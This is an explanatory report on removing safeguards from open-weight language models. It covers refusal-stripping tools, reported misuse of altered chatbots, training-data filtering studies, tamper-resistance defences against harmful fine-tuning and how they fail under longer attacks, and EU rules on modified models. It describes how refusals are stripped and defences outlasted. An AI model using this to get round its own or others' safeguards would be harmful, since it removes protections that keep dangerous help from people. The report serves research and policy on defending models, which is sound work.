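Making such a copy now takes little skill. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, reporters used free software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. With Alice, an AI security company, they also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child abuse. The Financial Times found that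 the models complied, but did not report checking whether the code worked or the answers about weapons were correct.

The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If his download figure is right, the models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, nearly nine times the average for the celebrity models on Civitai. The number of users is still unknown, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

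He compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. People interviewed by NPR also mentioned legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. A count of altered models therefore includes an unknown number that people downloaded for good reasons.

The companies involved did not promise to stop this. Google called the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its own models before launch. GitHub, which hosts the software, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code with educational value for the security community.

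A survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys comes a little closer to measuring use. Over 293 days, they examined computers that run open-weight language models and are reachable from the internet. According to a Reuters story carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management in January 2026, they found thousands of models and hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. The researchers could read the standing instructions for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 per cent of these could enable harmful activity. That is just under 2 per cent of all the models they observed, but the share among the other three-quarters may have been higher or lower.

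Someone had at least installed these models and given them instructions, which download counts cannot show. But the survey did not establish that any of them had caused harm, and it missed every copy on a computer that outsiders cannot reach, where a careful criminal would keep one. The owner of an exposed computer may be a victim, since the researchers warned that hackers could take over such machines and use the models to write spam, phishing messages or disinformation.

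Some people can now use an altered chatbot without running it themselves. In September 2026, a company launched a service that offers customers models that don't refuse requests, and it had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to the cybersecurity news site SC Media. A service like this could offer models far too large for a home computer. It also restores some of the control lost when developers release a model's weights, because the operator can see what customers ask and a government can shut the service down.

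People who download altered models also put themselves at risk. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026) repeats a Japanese news story about a security researcher who scanned more than 3 million entries on Hugging Face and found malicious software in five "uncensored" models. Some of it could steal saved passwords. This third-hand account of one person's findings is weak evidence, but such an attack is plausible because anyone who wants a chatbot without refusals has to trust whoever altered it, often an anonymous stranger.

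### Attacks and plots

What people have actually done with altered chatbots is mostly a matter of anecdote. WXXI News gives a few examples:

- Several accounts on X said that they had used altered models to generate pornography.
- Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit.
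- A user of a cybercrime forum wanted AI to make scam calls, and another user recommended software that removes refusals.

The first two are claims of use by people who may have been boasting, and the third shows only an intention. A model called "uncensored" has not always been altered, because some models never had much safety training.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information these chatbots provide than about their encouragement. He described altered models that cheerfully approved of a plan for a bomb, and imagined the effect on a person with nobody else to talk to. Tests of dangerous knowledge would not detect this danger, and a small model could pose it as easily as a large one. So far, this concern is based on what researchers have seen in demonstrations, not on known cases.

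By mid-2026, counter-terrorism researchers had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which terrorists and other attackers used AI for operational help. These cases were linked to more than 70 deaths, but some of the attackers might have succeeded without AI, so the deaths do not measure what it added. The researchers counted at least 11 different tools but did not separate altered models from ordinary chatbots.

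The most substantial report of criminals using an open-weight model concerns hacking. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in Bloomberg. Ding and Anderson do not say whether the hackers had fine-tuned the model or altered it in any other way.

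The hackers may not have needed to change anything, since refusals hardly hindered the UK's AI Security Institute when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking. Even unaltered, open weights help attackers because, as Ding and Anderson point out, hackers can run the model on their own machines and configure it as they like.

Altering a model matters much more for deepfakes than for scam e-mails. A general image generator can, at best, reproduce the faces of famous people. To depict a particular private person, a user has to train or find an adapter for that person's face, unless another tool can work directly from a photograph. A scammer can often get a persuasive e-mail from an unaltered chatbot by describing it as ordinary business correspondence.

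The short list of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that people rarely misuse altered chatbots. Nobody monitors a chatbot on a private laptop, so investigators may learn of its misuse only if the user boasts or the police seize the computer. Images are easier to trace and count because offenders share them. The difference in evidence between image generators and chatbots may therefore partly reflect how visible their results are rather than how much harm each has done.

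## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous material out of training

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Data filtering means removing dangerous material from the data before training a model on it. If filtering works, a model whose refusals have been stripped out will try to answer questions about the dangerous subject but lack the knowledge to answer them. The attacker then has to train it on the subject, which takes good data and expertise. Removing refusals is easier, and can take ten examples or a few minutes with free software.

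Dombrowski and colleagues measure a model's danger by two factors, compliance and accuracy. Safety training lowers compliance, which an attacker can easily restore. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lowers accuracy instead. The best evidence that this reduction lasts comes from small research models and concerns biology. Moonshot tried filtering to reduce a commercial model's hacking skills and reported a modest effect.

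### Two stages of filtering

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, and published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were used in a separate stage, which many developers call mid-training, with more instructional and specialised text.

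The filter begins with a keyword search. The researchers used a large Llama model to list terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks.

A keyword search alone can flag harmless documents, such as a notice that mentions pathogens while telling people to cover their coughs. Flagged documents can therefore go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 examples, including biology documents labelled by experts.

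They compared two versions of the filter with no filter at all:

- **The strong filter** skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged. That was 8.42 per cent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in mid-training.
- **The weak filter** was just as strict in pretraining but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96 per cent.

The models with filtered data read a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

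Filtering took very little computing power. As a share of the cost of training, it is

$$\text{share} = \frac{F_0 + F_D}{8.32\,P\,D}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and 8.32 is the number of operations per parameter per token in these runs. $F_0$ is the one-off cost of preparing the filter, about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and $F_D$ is the cost of running it over the data, about $0.8 \times 10^{20}$. Training took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so the share was 0.83 per cent even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both stages. $F_D$ grows with the amount of data but not with the size of the model. A model ten times larger that read the same data would bring the share down to about 0.08 per cent, so a large developer can hardly plead the cost of computing as a reason not to filter.

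### What the filtered models knew

To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the full set right, so the researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they gave the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

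| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing gets about 25 per cent of the biology questions right. After correction for this, the unfiltered model scored 24 per cent when it saw the options together, and the filtered models scored 12 to 14 per cent. When the models had to assess each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 15 per cent and the filtered models scored close to zero. Filtering therefore removed between about two-fifths and nearly all of the knowledge that the tests could detect, depending on the filter and the format. Some of the filtered models' remaining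 score in the easier format may come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

Filtering did no clear harm to general ability. General scores were higher with the weak filter, but nearly all of the gain came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves general ability.

Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. The team trained it only until it passed 50 per cent on the full WMDP biology test, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to remove than it would in a current model of the same size. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering.

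### Ten thousand updates of retraining

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that the filter was meant to remove, for about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. Two of the runs changed all the weights, and two others trained adapters instead.

The filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models to which the team had added defences after pretraining. Earlier defences of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred updates. The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning, but it helped run the study, so it is not an independent judge.

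After the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles, the filtered models scored no higher on hazardous biology either. Llama 2's refusals, by contrast, had weakened after training on everyday instructions. New training can weaken refusals by accident, but a model can't learn virology from articles about other subjects.

In the University of Oxford's announcement, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. That claim is too strong. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues write that this is not very much, and that someone who can run 100 updates can almost certainly run thousands. They add that other attacks might work better than theirs.

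Deep Ignorance predicts that an attacker's main obstacle would be obtaining the data. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and the paper estimates that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars' worth of suitable material and considerable expert time. Material that is actually dangerous may be even harder to assemble. The expense and effort would stop most individuals, but not the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who could then publish the altered model for anyone to use.

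The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the results into the mid-training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at spotting plausible answers.

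### When the information is in the prompt

Filtered models can still use information left out of their training if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without that summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary. A defence added by later training could stop them from using it, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

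This matters because many people now connect models to web search. OpenAI found that most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, and filtering prevents neither. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, the user could find it too, so the model adds little. That is true of a single fact on one page, but it is less convincing when the useful information is spread over dozens of technical papers that a novice could not follow, because language models are good at explaining and combining them. The 1,000 questions did not test this, since each needed only one summary.

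### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026, with the full weights to follow by 4 November. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, too many to run on a personal computer, but other developers could distil smaller models from it.

According to Maier (2026), Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both but kept the general coding work.

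K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions removal only from those two later stages. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking in its original pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data from the beginning.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test that requires the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) gives Moonshot's scores for four models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

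| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

If these unverified figures are correct, the new training would have raised Kimi's score by 57.2 points without filtering, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

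More attempts could make up much of the difference. Maier reports that the model had three attempts at each task. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, a score of 90.5 per cent would imply a chance of success of about 0.54 on each attempt, and 81.0 per cent would imply about 0.43. At 0.43, five attempts would bring the score above 90.5 per cent. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because tasks differ in difficulty and a model that fails one often repeats its mistake. Even so, two more attempts take little extra effort on a machine that the attacker controls.

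The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to Moonshot. Kimi scored below DeepSeek's model, but would have scored above it without filtering. If the figures are right, filtering kept Kimi from offering more hacking ability than the open models people could already download, so the marginal risk of releasing it was small, at least on this test and for an unaltered copy.

Moonshot's stated aim was looser than that. The Indian Express quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a rule slows the spread of hacking ability but doesn't cap it, because the permitted level can rise with every new closed model.

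Other Chinese companies took related steps in the same weeks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, while Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Keeping the weights private is the more reliable protection, but it also gives up the benefits of an open release.

### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, an American non-profit research organisation, trained its open-weight model Evo 2 on DNA sequences instead of text. To limit misuse, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Boyi Wei and colleagues later found that fine-tuning could restore the missing ability in some cases.

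AISI got similar results with protein models, where filtering worked but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Filtering has therefore given less encouraging results in two kinds of biological model than in the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a developer can't assume that leaving data out will protect a released model for long.

### Facts in few documents, skills in many

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. Filtering has not given lasting protection when developers removed only a niche scientific topic or tried to prevent a simple tendency such as toxicity. When only a niche topic is removed, closely related material usually stays in the training data, which would leave an attacker less to teach the model.

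O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, but these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better against knowledge than against propensities such as toxicity. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them can't work it out, whereas a model can be rude or go along with a criminal's request without having read any particular document. The same reasoning suggests that filtering can do little about fraudulent e-mails, which require only fluent, plausible prose.

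Hacking lies somewhere in between. Some of it is specific knowledge, such as how a certain kind of attack works, which a filter can remove. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it, and a model gains that understanding from ordinary code. To remove it, Moonshot would have had to give up much of the coding ability it was selling. Casper and colleagues treat the overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering, and Moonshot's result is what one would expect if the overlap is large.

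Filtering had little visible effect in gpt-oss, where OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half, so it is not enough for a subject to be separable. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed everything with two suspicious words. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter may matter a lot, and complain that developers rarely publish how much they removed. The UK AI Security Institute says Anthropic had more success, reducing harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

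### What filtering takes from researchers

A filter can miss dangerous documents or remove harmless ones. Suppose a share $h$ of all documents is dangerous, and the filter catches a share $r$ of those but also removes a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Then

$$\text{missed} = h(1-r) \qquad \text{harmless share of removals} = \frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h)+rh}$$

If 0.5 per cent of 100 million training documents are dangerous, a filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones still misses 5,000. If it also removes 8 per cent of the harmless documents, 94 per cent of what it removes is harmless, because dangerous documents are so rare.

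By the classifier's estimate, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were probably unrelated to biological threats. The strong filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues also made a much looser version, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be about biological threats, and that removed just 0.94 per cent. They released a model trained with the looser filter but left it out of the main tests, so it is uncertain whether such a filter would protect a model as well.

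The general tests do not capture the whole loss. O'Brien and colleagues report no damage to unrelated abilities, but people in related fields would miss the removed material. For example, WMDP's biology section covers viral vectors, which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells. A lower score on those questions counts as a success for the filter, but it also means the model is less useful to a gene therapist. When the team measured knowledge of ordinary biology, it left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions.

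Researchers can get some of this back because filtered models can use information in the prompt. For example, a virologist can give the model papers that were left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could also connect it to a database of the removed material, only for customers the company trusts. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, since anyone who has the documents can supply them.

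## Six defences against harmful fine-tuning, tested under longer training

Developers have to filter training data before building a model, and filtering suits some dangers better than others. Researchers have therefore also tried to improve the tamper resistance of finished models, which is how well their safeguards survive changes to the weights. Many of these defences did well in their inventors' tests, but those tests usually stopped the attack after a fixed amount of training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the defences by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

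An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. A defence can therefore succeed either by making the harmful training fail or by making it ruin the model's general ability. Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a practical defence can do is make that fine-tuning too onerous.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

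Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences. They call 12 of them anchoring, because the defender tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn that behaviour but is meant to make its general ability collapse.

A common form of anchoring prepares the model for small changes to its weights:

$$L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

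Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for a change to them, and $\Delta$ for the set of changes the defender prepares for. $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The defender looks for the change in $\Delta$ that does the most damage, then adjusts $\theta$ so that this change does little damage. Nothing in the formula protects the model against changes outside $\Delta$.

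Self-destruction ties harmful learning to a loss of ability. A simplified version of one such method, SEAM, is

$$L_{\text{destruct}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mu\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

where $g_h$ is the direction in which the loss on harmful answers rises fastest, $g_c$ is the same for ordinary tasks, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term. The fraction is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, so the defender's training pushes them apart. A harmful update moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and this changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

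$$-\eta\, g_c\cdot g_h$$

If the directions oppose each other, this value is positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. But the calculation holds only near the released weights. Both directions change as fine-tuning changes the weights, and after many updates the directions may no longer oppose each other.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

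Another approach is to simulate the attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. The defender repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model for harm, measures how safe the copy still is, and adjusts the original so that later copies will come out safer. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

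$a$ is an attack drawn at random from a collection $\mathcal{A}$, $a(\theta)$ is the set of weights it produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the original keeps its general ability. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between the two losses.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few updates, but then the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

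They applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and tested it with up to 26 attacks, most 500 updates long. The undefended model scored 70.5 per cent on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology. TAR cut this to 28.1 per cent, little better than guessing, and the average after the attacks was only 35.2 per cent. A model with an earlier defence went back up to 64.9 per cent. However, TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

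TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary chat model. The defended model's score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR did less well in other researchers' tests. Xiangyu Qi and others, cited by Zloczower and colleagues, found that changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data overturned conclusions from TAR's original evaluation. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested TAR on the similar Llama 3.1 model with five training set-ups. TAR withstood the gentlest set-up for about 500 updates. In the other four, the model's biology score rose from 29 per cent to between 61 and 64 per cent after an average of 66 to 126 updates. That was still two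 to four times as many updates as several other defences survived.

TAR is fairly typical in this respect. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defences have withstood several hundred updates.

### Six defences, four models

Zloczower and colleagues did not include TAR in their own experiment. They chose four anchoring methods and two self-destruction methods.

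| Defence | Strategy | What the defender trains the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Keep refusing when its internal activity is disturbed |
| VAA | Anchoring | Keep refusing when its weights are disturbed, with most attention to the examples it handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Unlearn harmful answers in a way that survives small changes to the weights |
| Booster | Anchoring | Learn little from one simulated harmful update |
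| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Produce only an error message in ordinary conversation after one simulated harmful update |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that unlearning this habit damages its ability to follow instructions |

The researchers applied each defence to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on harmful examples in three runs, which differed only in how far each update moved the weights. Each run went through the data three times. At 21 points during training, they measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 with a StrongREJECT judge, and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

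The harmfulness score rose in all 72 runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model.

The defences did worst on Llama 3.1. With the largest updates, all six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

Some of the other results are more favourable to the defences. The table gives four runs, all with the largest updates.

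| Defence and model | Harmfulness, at release and at the end | General ability, at release and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low in all three runs, the clearest success in the study. But it also cut the model's general ability score from 66.4 per cent to 42.5 per cent before any attack, a loss that few developers would accept in a model they release.

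VAA protected Qwen3 differently, by leaving the final model about as accurate as guessing on four-option questions, so it would be of little use to a criminal. CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr ability fell by only about 7 points, while harmfulness rose almost as high as on Llama 3.1. With Vaccine, the attacker ended up with a more capable Llama 2 than the one originally released.

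Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and used only one harmful dataset. They adapted SAM-unlearning from a method for removing knowledge of hazardous biology, so its result is weak evidence of how well the method works for its original purpose. They did not test any method that tries to remove harmful information from the model's internal activity. Such methods may last longer, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing information cannot, by itself, guarantee that an attack will need any minimum number of training updates.

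On the other hand, the researchers did not tailor the attack to any of the defences, but a determined attacker could.

### The attacker chooses last

The developer defends the model once, before release. The attacker then studies the weights and decides how long to train. The developer could prepare for longer attacks, but it has to choose a length in advance, and the attacker can exceed it. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a durable defence therefore has to hold for longer than the training used to build and test it.

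In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and others recommended a similar test for defences against attacks that alter a model's inputs. The tester checks whether running the attack for twice as long makes it more successful.

The extra training is also cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If each update costs one cent, a defence that raises the number an attacker needs from 50 to 5,000 makes the attack 100 times longer but adds only $49.50 to its cost.

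### Whom delay can stop

A defence that only delays harmful fine-tuning can still be useful. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from attacks by motivated people. A company that briefly fine-tunes a model on its own documents does not intend to remove the model's refusals, and a defence that withstands a few hundred updates might preserve them. An amateur who wants an altered model may also give up when the first attempt fails or produces gibberish, since working out what went wrong takes more skill than restarting the training.

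An amateur can skip the training, because other people have already published thousands of altered chatbots. Defences that delay training would therefore help most against alterations that nobody has shared, such as training on an unusual subject.

Rosati and colleagues also worked out how far delay can go in theory. Where the loss curves sharply, training has to proceed in small steps or it overshoots. For the best standard method, under simplifying assumptions, the number of updates needed is about

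$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa d^2}{\epsilon}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature, $d$ is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and $\epsilon$ is how close to the lowest loss the attacker needs to get. Making the curvature 10,000 times greater therefore makes the attack 100 times longer. The team's own defence rescales some of the weights to increase the curvature while leaving the model's answers unchanged. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

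They proved that this slows training if nobody tries to get round it, but that an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed, though this makes the model proportionately larger. The second result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, so they conclude that future defences will need to work differently.

This defence also slows every kind of fine-tuning, because curvature does not depend on the trainer's intentions. A hospital adapting the model for medical notes would face the same obstacle as a criminal, and would probably be less willing to make the effort to remove it.

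### Training against longer simulated attacks

Booster simulates a single harmful update, and TAR simulates 64. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in China, presents PATCHER, a method that simulates several hundred. Repeating such a long attack for every update of the defence would cost too much. PATCHER therefore records the total change that one simulated attack makes to the weights, and reuses it for many updates:

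$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, $\delta$ is the recorded change, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains the model to stay safe after an attack like $\delta$, and the second keeps it safe before one. PATCHER took 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, depending on how the team ran it.

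The team trained three base models to follow instructions, added the defences, and then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples mixed with a larger number of school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered afterwards, as a simple average over three sets of requests.

| Defence | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
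| Ordinary safety training | 51.1% | 54.4% | 76.8% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 60.4% | 80.8% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 53.4% | 76.8% |
| TAR | 88.1% | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 28.2% | 46.0% |

PATCHER did best on all three models, although its advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 59 per cent on the smallest model to 40 per cent on the largest. TAR's poor results may be partly due to the set-up, because the team trained the two smaller TAR models itself, with its own data.

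The figures also depend heavily on the AI judge that decided which answers were harmful. The team had four other judges rate the smallest model's answers. PATCHER still came first every time, but its advantage over ordinary safety training dropped to between 22 and 27 per cent, not much larger than the variation between PATCHER's own runs. A student who rated a sample by hand agreed with between 74 and 81 per cent of the main judge's harmful ratings, but this does not settle which judge to trust on the size of the improvement.

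The team also tested PATCHER against a wide range of other attacks. It cut the success rate of one method of tricking the model with specially written prompts from 53.5 to 15.0 per cent. It was weaker against larger datasets and some other training methods and objectives, a few of which pushed the share of harmful answers above 40 per cent. Against adapters, it was about as weak as ordinary safety training in some tests. In others, the share of harmful answers exceeded 60 per cent, though the other defences did worse. This is a serious gap because adapters are the cheapest common way to fine-tune a model.

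Adapters also worked less well for harmless purposes. The defended model scored 29.6 per cent on mathematics after full fine-tuning but no more than 20.0 per cent with an adapter. The team suspects that training a model to be less affected by small changes to its weights also makes useful changes less effective.

PATCHER remained effective when the attack continued for longer on the same data, and its lead over the other methods stayed about the same. That is encouraging, because longer training weakened the six defences in the other study. But the standard attack in PATCHER's tests used only 200 harmful examples, while Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 and no harmless ones. They did not test PATCHER, and its weakness against larger datasets is a reason to doubt that it would do as well against their attack.

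## Rules for altered models in Europe, the United States and China

None of the defences tested so far reliably stops a determined person from altering an open-weight model, so lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the altered copy. In the European Union, someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a small model's refusals can take less than a millionth of that amount. American and Chinese rules mostly apply to the largest models. Criminal law can cover an altered model of any size, but such laws are easiest to write for models made for a single illegal purpose.

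### Europe: one third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and places it on the market. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who has these duties.

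A person who modifies someone else's model can also become a provider under the EU AI Act. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

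The rules differ for the original developer. Its own later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model, however much compute it uses, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

Training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The table applies this to a model with 8 billion parameters.

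| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Fixed threshold, if the original is unknown | About 690 billion | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Fine-tuning on a fairly large dataset | 10 million | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ |

The fine-tuning would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach one third of the original. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so it cancels out, and the rule comes down to a comparison of tokens:

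$$D_{\text{fine-tuning}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,D_{\text{original}}$$

Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* falls far short of the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens, while a third of the original training would have been 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as many.

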